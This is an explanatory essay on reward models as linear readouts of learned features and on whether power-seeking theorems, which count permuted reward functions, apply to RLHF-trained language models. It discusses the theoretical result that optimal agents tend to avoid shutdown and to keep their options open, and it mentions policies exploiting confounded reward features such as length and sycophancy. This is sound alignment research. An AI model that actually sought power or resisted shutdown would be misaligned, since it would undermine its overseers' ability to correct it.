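# Reward models as linear readouts of learned features, and what this means for power-seeking arguments

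## How a reward model scores text, and how power-seeking theorems count rewards

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgements and then use its scores to train a language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Power-seeking theorems come from a separate literature about agents that choose actions to maximise a reward. According to these theorems, in many environments most reward functions make it best for the agent to stay active and keep its options open. Because "most" here refers to a count of reward functions, whether the theorems apply to systems trained with RLHF depends in part on which reward functions a reward model can turn out to be.

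### From comparisons to a single number

Reward models are trained on human comparisons of texts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best one. They had tried asking for absolute grades, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Comparisons are noisy too. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a larger operation in which labellers from a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

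Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, separate a language model into two parts. The backbone turns the text so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. An output layer then turns the hidden state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and from those scores the model draws its next token. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the hidden state had 1,280 entries and the vocabulary 50,257 tokens, so the output layer held about 64 million weights. A reward model has no next token to choose. Its builders remove the output layer and put in its place a single column of 1,280 weights, the reward head, which starts at random values. The score is

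r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b

where x is the prompt, y the response, h(x, y) the hidden state at the last token, w the column of weights and b a constant. The product w·h means: multiply matching entries and add up the results.

Only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response, because each hidden state in these models depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Standard training also ignores the scores at every other position. As a result, the scores are unreliable for unfinished responses. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports that ordinary reward models of various sizes picked the better of two complete responses 84% to 94% of the time, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given just the first half of each response, which is close to chance.

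Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the small linear head as the most common implementation, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents it as typical. *CRISP* (2026), which builds reward models for cultural propriety, uses the formula above unchanged and trains the backbone and the head together. *OR Else* (2026) instead freezes the backbone and replaces the linear head with a small non-linear network of about a million weights. Razin and colleagues also study implicit reward models, which have no head and derive the reward from the probability the language model assigns to the response. Much of the reward used in training now comes from other sources. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists automatic checks on mathematics and code, and rubrics whose criteria a language model assesses one at a time. *RubricBench* (2026) describes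 a shift from single-score models towards rubric-based judges of this kind. The algebra below applies to reward models with a linear head.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

To connect scores with choices, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and puts the chance that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 at p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If one writes each strength as e^r and divides top and bottom by e^r₁, the result depends only on the difference between the scores:

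P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people really made come out as probable, which means minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Two equal scores give a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and the loss falls towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. Putting the reward head into the difference gives

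r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = (w·h₁ + b) − (w·h₂ + b) = w·(h₁ − h₂).

The constant b cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so comparisons can't determine it. The same is true of any amount added to the scores of all responses to one prompt, since labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 3 can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* sets the zero by choosing b so that the labellers' own demonstration answers average a score of 0. Comparisons do constrain the scale, because doubling w doubles every difference in score, which makes the predicted preferences more confident and changes the loss.

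For example, suppose the hidden state has three entries instead of thousands, and the readout has weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.0) and bias b = 0.3. The model scores two responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Hidden state h | w·h | Score r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0.4, 0.7) | 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.7 | 2.0 |
| B | (0.5, 1.2, 0.9) | 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.7 | 1.0 |

The difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 73%. With b = 50, the scores would be 51.7 and 50.7, and the prediction would still be 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B.

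When A is the chosen response, training changes the weights w in proportion to (1 − 0.73) × (h_A − h_B), or 0.27 × (1.0, −0.8, −0.2). A step of size 0.1 takes w to roughly (0.83, −0.52, 0.99), and the predicted probability rises from 0.73 to 0.74. The first factor shrinks as this probability rises, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little. Because the second factor is h_A − h_B, the weights can respond only to differences between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen responses in a dataset are always both more accurate and longer, the comparisons can't distinguish a reward for accuracy from a reward for length.

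### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A single entry of h may not stand for anything a person could name, so researchers look for features, which are quantities that can be read off the hidden state. A feature is usually represented by a direction, a vector v for which v·h is large when some property is present and small when it is absent. The feature map is the function that takes a text to its feature values. Adding αv to the final hidden state changes the score by exactly α(w·v), so a feature's effect on the reward depends on how its direction lies relative to w. In the example above, the direction v = (0.5, 0.8, 0) has w·v = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so moving along it doesn't change the score, even though w gives weight to both of the entries involved. Nadaf (2026) uses *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, to extract such directions by contrasting hidden states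 from different kinds of text (such as confident and hedged), and reports how closely each direction aligns with w.

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether hidden states carry a given piece of information. The researcher gathers texts with a known label, such as true and false statements, runs them through the backbone without altering it, and fits a vector v and a constant c so that σ(v·h + c) predicts the label. High accuracy on new texts shows that the hidden states carry the information, but not that the reward head uses it, since w·v can be close to zero even for an accurate probe. The reward head is similar to a probe for human preference, except that in models such as *CRISP* training also changes the backbone, so the hidden states adapt to the task.

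Probing requires the researcher to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without that. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

The directions d are the same for every text, and for any particular text almost all the amounts f are zero. Researchers infer what a direction represents from the texts in which its amount is largest. Because the reward head is linear, applying it to the sum gives a score of approximately f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … plus a constant. Each w·d is approximately how much the score changes per unit of that feature, and anyone with the weights can compute it without running the model on any text.

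This decomposition shows how a score breaks down into parts, but not what would change the score, because the backbone is not linear, even though the head is. Nadaf ranked the internal components of two widely used reward models by their calculated linear contribution to the score, and again by how much the score changed after swapping each component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response. The two rankings did not match, with an average correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.

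### What training does with the score

Once the reward model is ready, attention turns to the policy, the language model under training. It receives a prompt, writes a response, gets a score, and the episode ends. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically one called proximal policy optimisation, then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it maximises is not the bare score. Ziegler and colleagues used

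R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the model from which training started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Responses that the policy has made much more likely than they used to be pay a price. The main reason is that the reward model learned from text written by the starting model, and its scores deserve less trust far from there. Ziegler and colleagues could also reduce the problem by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed and refitting the reward model to them. On one summarisation task labellers preferred the policy trained this way 71% of the time.

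For a given reward model, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). The constant b multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, so it drops out here too. For responses A and B above, whose scores differ by 1.0, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a modest difference in score can almost completely determine what the trained model does.

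### Permuting rewards and counting the results

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued informally that capable agents would seek power in pursuit of almost any goal, because survival and resources help with most objectives. Sceptics replied that this projects human drives onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) examines how much of the argument can be proved. It uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

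In power-seeking theorems, the power of a state is roughly how well an optimal agent can do from there, on average across many reward functions. A state that gives the agent more options therefore has more power, whatever the agent wants. For example, suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

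Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the central argument with a simplified version of Pac-Man. The agent can go left, where a ghost kills it, or right, where it can choose a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three possible outcomes have these rewards: 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. An agent that maximises this reward walks into the ghost. We can then assign the same three numbers to the outcomes in every possible order.

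| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

Survival is the best option in four of the six rows. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations, and the table lists the whole orbit of the reward function in the first row.

The argument does not depend on the numbers 10, 5 and 0. If a reward function makes death strictly best, swapping death's reward with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. No two of these swaps produce the same function, so each function that favours death can be matched with two that favour survival and are matched with no other function. In every orbit, functions that favour survival therefore outnumber those that favour death by at least two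 to one. Repeated values only make the orbit smaller. For example, the rewards (1, 0, 0) have three versions instead of six, and one of them favours death. If there were a thousand outcomes besides death, all with different rewards, death would be best in one of every 1,001 versions.

Turner and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for optimal policies. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes open to the agent after one choice include a relabelled copy of those open after another, then at least as many reward functions in each orbit favour the first choice as favour the second. Their main application is shutdown. If shutdown is modelled as a state that the agent can never leave, it is only one of the possible long-run outcomes, so agents that maximise their average reward will tend to avoid it. The theorem covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments with the right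 symmetries. Turner and colleagues state that it does not prove that real systems will seek power.

The later paper by Turner and Tadepalli no longer requires the agent to be optimal. The agent only has to be retargetable, meaning that permuting the parameters that steer it can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. An agent that walks into the ghost whatever its parameters are is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that using a reward function to train a network does not ensure that the trained agent will pursue that reward elsewhere.

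### The assumption of permutation closure

Every step of the count uses permuted reward functions, so we can use the count to predict what will happen only if somebody might plausibly end up with those permuted rewards. A class of reward functions is closed under permutation when permuting any member gives another member. Turner and Tadepalli note that their simplest theorem implicitly assumes this. Their stronger theorem explicitly requires only that the particular permutations used in the proof never lead outside the class. Where a class is not closed, they count only the part of the orbit that lies inside it.

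In the Pac-Man example, suppose a designer always scores death at zero and gives positive points for fruit. Every reward function in that class favours survival. Suppose another designer also scores death at zero, but subtracts points for the energy the agent uses to reach fruit and gives none for the fruit itself. Every reward function in that class favours death. Neither class is closed under permutation, because swapping death's zero with the cherry's reward gives death a value that the designer never uses. The two-thirds figure from the full orbit therefore understates the share of reward functions that favour survival in the first class and overstates it in the second.

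A second difficulty is that the count weights every member of the orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some members than others in practice, because designers try to write good reward functions. They reply that it may still be hard to pick out the members that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. That seems fair as far as it goes, but it assumes that the dangerous members are among those a designer could pick by mistake.

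Permuting rewards over outcomes requires that any outcome be able to take the reward of any other, and a learned reward model may not allow this. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10^470 different texts of a hundred tokens, but a reward head has only a few thousand weights. As long as the backbone stays fixed, varying those weights produces only weighted sums of what the backbone already computes (the linear reward class). For example, suppose the hidden state has a single entry h, which is 0 for death, 1 for cherry and 2 for apple. Then w·h + b can rank death or apple first but never cherry, and of the six rows in the table it can produce only (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 10).

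However, ordinary training also changes the backbone, and permuting the weights on features instead of the rewards on outcomes gives a separate power-seeking count under some conditions. We therefore can't apply the two-thirds figure to language models without knowing which reward functions preference training can reach. It also matters whether the features represent the state of the world, the wording of the text, or whatever the evaluator tends to approve.

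## The case that linear rewards on features are the realistic class

In 2022 Turner argued that nobody could plausibly end up with most of the permuted rewards that the power-seeking theorems count. Pac-Man gains points for eating dots, and a football-playing AI gains points for a touchdown. In both cases a short rule ties the reward to something observable. If we shuffle the same rewards across all the states of the game, one state may get the maximum while a nearly identical one gets nothing, and no simple rule covers both. A designer can set each state's reward independently in a toy environment with six states, but hardly in one with a trillion. Practical objectives therefore depend on the state only through certain features. If each objective is a weighted sum of those features, the objectives form a linear reward class.

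An arbitrary ranking of a trillion states takes about 38 trillion bits to write down, nearly five terabytes. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit (*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, 2025), and the larger preference datasets discussed below hold between 40,000 and 80,000 comparisons. A reward function trained on this data must therefore get most of its structure from somewhere else. On the linear-readout view, that structure comes from features the network already computes.

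Roboticists used linear rewards on features before language model developers did. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes the leading methods of its time as learning rewards that are linear in hand-coded features. For a self-driving car, engineers might code features for avoiding collisions and keeping speed, then infer the weights from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues that hand-coding is a weakness because a person's corrections may not match any of the robot's features, in which case no choice of weights will help. A pretrained language model seems to solve much of this problem, since it supplies thousands of features that nobody had to code by hand.

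### What theorists gain from a fixed feature map

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, brought this assumption into the theory of RLHF for language models. They take the reward to be

r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y)

where φ is a known and fixed feature map with d entries and θ is a vector of d unknown weights. In a language model, they say, φ usually comes from removing the last layer of the pretrained network. So φ(x, y) is the hidden state h(x, y), and θ is the reward head w.

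With φ fixed, the Bradley-Terry model becomes logistic regression on differences between feature vectors. The loss is then convex in θ, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Zhu and colleagues show that, under some regularity conditions and with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated weights satisfy

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where θ* is the true weight vector, n the number of comparisons and C a constant. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound. The number of possible texts doesn't appear in it at all, which is a large part of the assumption's appeal.

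This guarantee is limited because the error on the left counts only in directions where the compared responses differed, so properties that always went together in the data, such as accuracy and length, cannot be separated. A policy optimised for the highest score can exploit this. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which the policy that maximises the estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Their remedy is to lower the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, which restores a guarantee for the policy under certain assumptions about coverage.

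The assumption has since become a convention. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, call the linear reward model "widely used", and Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, adopt it to study how to hide individual labellers' preferences. Li and colleagues also fitted a linear reward to the 4,096 numbers in the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 6,400 comparisons that their algorithm selected because its estimates for them were the most uncertain. The resulting reward agreed with about 70% of held-out labels, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

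The problem gets easier still if only some features matter. According to *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, the lower bound on estimation error scales with d/n in general, but with (k/n) log(d/k) when only k of the weights are nonzero. For 100 relevant features out of 4,096, the second bound is about eleven times smaller.

All this concerns an idealised reward model in which φ is fixed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's training can keep changing φ, and that they hold it fixed for simplicity.

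### Reward models with explicit features

Two recent systems build the class into their design. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, present SARM, a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse-autoencoder features. They first train the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using about a billion tokens of ordinary web text and keeping only the state at the last token of each sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter model this gives a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at a time. They then discard the upper half of the network and put a linear head directly on the features:

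r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … 

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i at the final token. They learn the weights from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. To find out what the features stand for, they gave GPT-4o the texts that activated each one and asked for a description.

| Feature | Description | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
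| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The feature labels are imprecise. For example, one of the texts listed for "ethical considerations" is a stock invitation to ask further questions. But changing the weights has the effect the algebra predicts. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. Editing w is therefore a practical way to move from one reward function in a linear class to another.

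SARM also performs well. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model ranks better responses above worse ones, the version truncated from the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6. Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model nearly twice its size, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the autoencoder contributes something beyond extra parameters. A smaller SARM with 2.7 billion parameters scored only 64.2.

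But SARM fixes only part of its feature map. Zhang and colleagues freeze the autoencoder while training all the backbone layers below it along with the head, so the texts that activate each dictionary entry can change.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) keep the backbone frozen. They run preferred and rejected responses through an existing autoencoder and count how often each feature is active in the two groups. They select the 128 features most associated with preferred responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones, then project the hidden state h onto those 256 directions. A small neural network with a hidden layer of 512 units turns the projections into a score, so the score isn't strictly linear in the features. A linear head would have made it an ordinary linear readout of h, restricted to the span of those directions. With 1,000 labelled examples and less than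 1% of the usual trainable parameters, SparseRM was the most accurate of the reward models compared on a truthfulness dataset, and beat most of the others on two safety datasets. For these narrow tasks, at least, the frozen network already computed nearly everything needed for the reward.

### Shared features, personal weights

The linear class would be realistic if real evaluators differed mainly in their weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) models them this way. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a single reward model can only match the majority's preference or average the two groups. The paper instead gives person h the reward φ(x, y)·w_h, where everyone shares the features φ and each person has their own weights w_h. The training method records which rater made each comparison and learns the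 features and the raters' weights together. For a new person, it freezes φ and fits only the weights.

The experiment used simulated people who each liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible people. The reward model had to learn its own features from the choices, without seeing the 13 properties. Given ten comparisons from a new person, it predicted that person's other choices about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance. Permuted weights are realistic in a population like this, because swapping the two weights of somebody who likes length and dislikes adverbs gives somebody else in the population.

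One comparison counts against a simple version of the view. Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model without distinguishing between raters, then refitted only its final layer for each new person. This did no better than making no adjustment. Features learned from pooled preferences apparently lacked what was needed to represent individuals, so varying w over the features of a standard reward model may produce a much narrower range of rewards than the number of weights suggests. The simulation also favors the method, because the simulated people had linear preferences. When public reward models stood in for people, the results were less dramatic, though the method still matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

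### The reward signals in use in 2026

Recent work still uses linear heads. *FLOORA* (2026), which trains language models to design floor plans, uses a reward model with a scalar head, rescales its score and combines it with automatic checks on the layout. The general-purpose recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for open-ended requests whose responses no program can verify, and subtracts a penalty proportional to length from the score. This penalty is in effect one more feature, with a weight the developers set by hand.

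Some large developers have moved away from this design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek stopped using conventional scalar reward models. Simple rules and test cases score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek uses rubrics and a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an evaluation. The model being trained also serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The feature map therefore changes throughout training and is far from a known, fixed φ.

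*GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of rule-based rewards, learned outcome reward models and generative reward models, along with more than 10,000 software tasks that have executable tests. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though developers often document them only in part. This evidence doesn't establish what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train on, but a defence of the linear class still has to cover judges, rubrics and tests as well as reward heads.

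### Judge models

A judge model can evaluate a response by answering yes or no to a question such as whether the response is good. The output layer of a language model holds a vector of weights u for every token, and the probability of a token is proportional to e^(u·h). Dividing the probability of "yes" by that of "no" and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = u_yes·h − u_no·h = (u_yes − u_no)·h.

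A judge that answers at once is therefore a reward model with a linear head. Its weights are w = u_yes − u_no, and they come from the model's existing vocabulary instead of a new column. (If the output layer also has a constant for each token, the difference between the two constants plays the part of b.)

Developers often use the probability of the answer as the reward, a method that *RRC* (2026) takes as its main baseline. If only the two answers count, this probability is σ(w·h). It ranks responses in the same order as the log-odds but compresses the differences at the extremes. For example, log-odds of 2 and 4 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98. A policy trained on the compressed scores therefore gains less reward from improving a response that the judge already scores highly.

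Most recent judges write a critique before they answer, and this changes the picture more. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) splits the output into two factors, the probability of the critique c and the probability of the verdict given that critique. The hidden state at the moment of the verdict is then h(x, y, c), and the overall chance of a "yes" is

P(yes) = Σ_c P(c | x, y) σ(w·h(x, y, c)).

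Suppose a judge's critique identifies an error in a proof half the time, with log-odds of −3 when it does and +3 when it doesn't. A single run gives the proof a score of about 0.05 or 0.95, and the average over many runs is 0.5. Most of the evaluation happens in the hundreds of tokens the judge generates before the linear readout. Changing w therefore alters how a finished critique is turned into a verdict, but not how often the critique identifies the error.

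*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that, among judges of creative writing, those that write out their reasoning first are more accurate than those that answer immediately, at every size studied, though by varying margins. Training also has a large effect. In one comparison, a judge trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the reference preferences 83% of the time, compared with 60% for an untrained judge. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two designs by having one model write the reasoning and a scalar reward model read it. The last step of this hybrid is linear, as the linear view expects, but its feature map includes a text-generating process, so that linearity tells us little about which rewards the system can represent.

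### Rubrics and tests

Rubrics fit the linear description more naturally, because their features are sentences that anyone can read. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, a language model marks each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion. After rescaling the marks to lie between 0 and 1, the developers take their weighted mean:

R_rubric = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

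If three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1, and a report earns 4, 2 and 0 marks out of 4 on them, its rubric reward is (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67. The full reward is another weighted sum, with 0.5 on the rubric reward, 0.2 each on format and citations, and 0.1 on the use of search. People choose these few weights on named features, much as Turner described.

Such a rubric applies to only one question, though, so there is no single φ whose weights could be permuted across all prompts. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), which deals with image generation, comes closer to the theorists' setup because it learns one compact set of weighted criteria from preference data and reuses it for every prompt. A neural network still assigns the marks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) even trains its marker by reinforcement learning to reproduce the median mark of several stronger models. The sum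 is linear in the marks, but each mark can be any function of the text.

Developers also don't always use the sum of the criterion scores as the reward. *AgentOmnia* (2026) converts both rubric-based and rule-based rewards into a 0 or 1. If a response earns 1 only when it meets every criterion, the reward is the product of the individual results, and no set of weights on the separate criteria reproduces it. With two criteria, for example, both weights would have to be 0 because meeting only one earns nothing, but then meeting both would also earn 0 instead of 1.

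The same holds for software tests. For GLM-5's coding tasks, the developers extract tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and tests that already pass and should keep passing. Whether a program passes all of them is a single indicator I, and a reward of the form wI + b is linear in it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that developers may also add rewards for style or length, and that a reliable check doesn't determine how much to reward. With the indicator alone, the class contains only two strict preferences, one for passing and one for failing, and no developer wants the second. The linear description is exact in this case, but with only one weight there is nothing to permute, so the orbit of the weight vector has a single member. Such rewards differ from one another in what the tests check.

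## The case that a linear head restricts nothing by itself

Take any reward function R, however complicated, and suppose that the backbone computes a hidden state with a single entry, h(x, y) = R(x, y). With w = 1 and b = 0, the score is

r(x, y) = 1 · h(x, y) + 0 = R(x, y).

Every reward function is linear in some feature, because the reward itself can be a feature. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes rewards as φ·w, with features φ and weights w, and calls this form "not restrictive" for that reason. We therefore can't infer from a linear head alone which reward a model computes, and any restriction on that reward has to come from the features.

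In the Pac-Man example, changing the backbone or adding a second entry to the hidden state can remove the restriction. With a single fixed entry of 0 for death, 1 for the cherry and 2 for the apple, no choice of w makes the cherry best. If training changes the backbone so that the entry becomes 0, 2 and 1, then w = 1 makes the cherry best. Now suppose the backbone is fixed but the hidden states have two entries, with (0, 0) for death, (1, 0) for the cherry and (0, 1) for the apple. We can produce any three rewards, and therefore all six rows of the earlier table, by setting b to the reward for death, w₁ to the cherry's reward minus death's, and w₂ to the apple's minus death's.

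A head with d weights and a constant can give any set of scores to d + 1 responses, as long as their hidden states are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). If each hidden state has 4,096 entries, the head can do this for 4,097 responses. The features restrict the reward only while they are fixed, and only because there are vastly more possible texts than features.

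### Varying the weights, the data or the whole network

The size of the class depends on what we allow to change.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Rewards this can produce |
|---|---|---|
| The head (w and b) | The backbone | Weighted sums of existing features |
| The preference data | The starting backbone and the training method | Whatever training produces from some dataset |
| Every weight in the network | The architecture | Anything a network of that design can compute |

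Some developers do train only the head. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a system that updates the reward model's head during policy training but freezes its language model. One reason to do this is that it takes less computing power. Another is that the language model has already learned general representations from a huge amount of text, whereas the head has only the preference data to learn from. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* describes frozen-backbone training as common when computing power or data is scarce, or as a baseline before full fine-tuning.

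Even when the features are frozen, a linear head can learn different rewards. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) finds that a linear head on frozen features from a vision-language model can make a strong reward model. The signals the head picks up depend on the layer it reads from and the comparisons used to train it, and models with similar benchmark scores can specialise in different things. Retraining on verified outputs from the policy made one such model better at choosing captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

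A linear head restricts a reward model very little if the whole network can change. Razin and colleagues trained a reward model on a task about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Each prompt described a graph. The chosen and rejected responses both listed its vertices in some order, but only the chosen order formed a Hamiltonian cycle. Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked 98% of unseen pairs correctly when fitted with a linear head. The model had to compare neighbouring vertices in the response with the connections listed in the prompt, and it did this entirely in the backbone.

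A linear head can also yield different rewards when training shapes the features differently. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that a standard reward model may inherit signals unrelated to preference from its backbone. Their method divides the hidden state into two parts and feeds only one to a linear reward head. They train a second head to predict preferences from the other part, while training the encoder to make those predictions fail. The resulting rewards depended less on length and sycophancy than those of ordinary models, although both used a linear reward head.

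A developer who wants a different reward usually collects different comparisons or gives labellers different instructions. The most realistic class of rewards is therefore the one obtained by varying the data. The less a dataset of ordinary size can change the features, the more closely this class resembles the linear reward class.

### The same rewards in other coordinates

Even with a fixed backbone, the individual entries of w mean less than they seem to. Suppose we replace every hidden state h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace w with A⁻ᵀw (the transpose of A's inverse, applied to w). Then

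(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h,

so every score stays the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use transformations like this one to separate facts about what a model computes from facts about the coordinates that describe it.

For example, in the earlier reward model with three-entry hidden states, we could replace the first entry of each hidden state with the first entry minus the second.

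| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.8, −0.5, 1.0) | (0.8, 0.3, 1.0) |
| Hidden state of response A | (1.5, 0.4, 0.7) | (1.1, 0.4, 0.7) |
| Hidden state of response B | (0.5, 1.2, 0.9) | (−0.7, 1.2, 0.9) |
| w·h for A | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| w·h for B | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The second entry has the same values in both versions, but its weight changes from −0.5 to 0.3. Someone reading the weights one by one would conclude that the original model penalises whatever the second entry measures and the transformed model rewards it, even though both models give every text the same reward. A single coordinate therefore has no fixed meaning, and a count of "most" rewards based on permuting the entries of w depends on the choice of coordinates.

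Directions in the space of hidden states transform differently from weights. A direction v becomes Av, so w·v, the change in score from adding v to the final hidden state, is the same in all coordinates. But the cosine between w and v, a common measure of how closely two vectors align, depends on the coordinates. In the example, the cosine between w and the difference h_A − h_B falls from 0.56 to 0.38, while the difference in score remains 1.0. Nadaf uses cosines of this kind to report alignments for directions such as agreement and verbosity.

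One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the coordinates are a fact about the model a developer actually has. Yao and colleagues accept this. They reply that a property that depends on the coordinates is a property of that training run, and anyone who claims it holds more generally must show that it is stable across random seeds and runs.

A change of coordinates can affect which reward training finds, even when it doesn't change which rewards are available. When a gradient step on the comparison of response A with response B changes only w, the score of a third response changes in proportion to h₃·(h_A − h_B). In the new coordinates, the corresponding product is (Ah₃)·A(h_A − h_B), which is generally different unless the matrix A only rotates or reflects the space. Two backbones with the same linear reward class can therefore generalise differently from the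 same data. Razin and colleagues similarly find that, in reward models with a linear head, training on one response affects the score of another mainly through the hidden states of the two responses.

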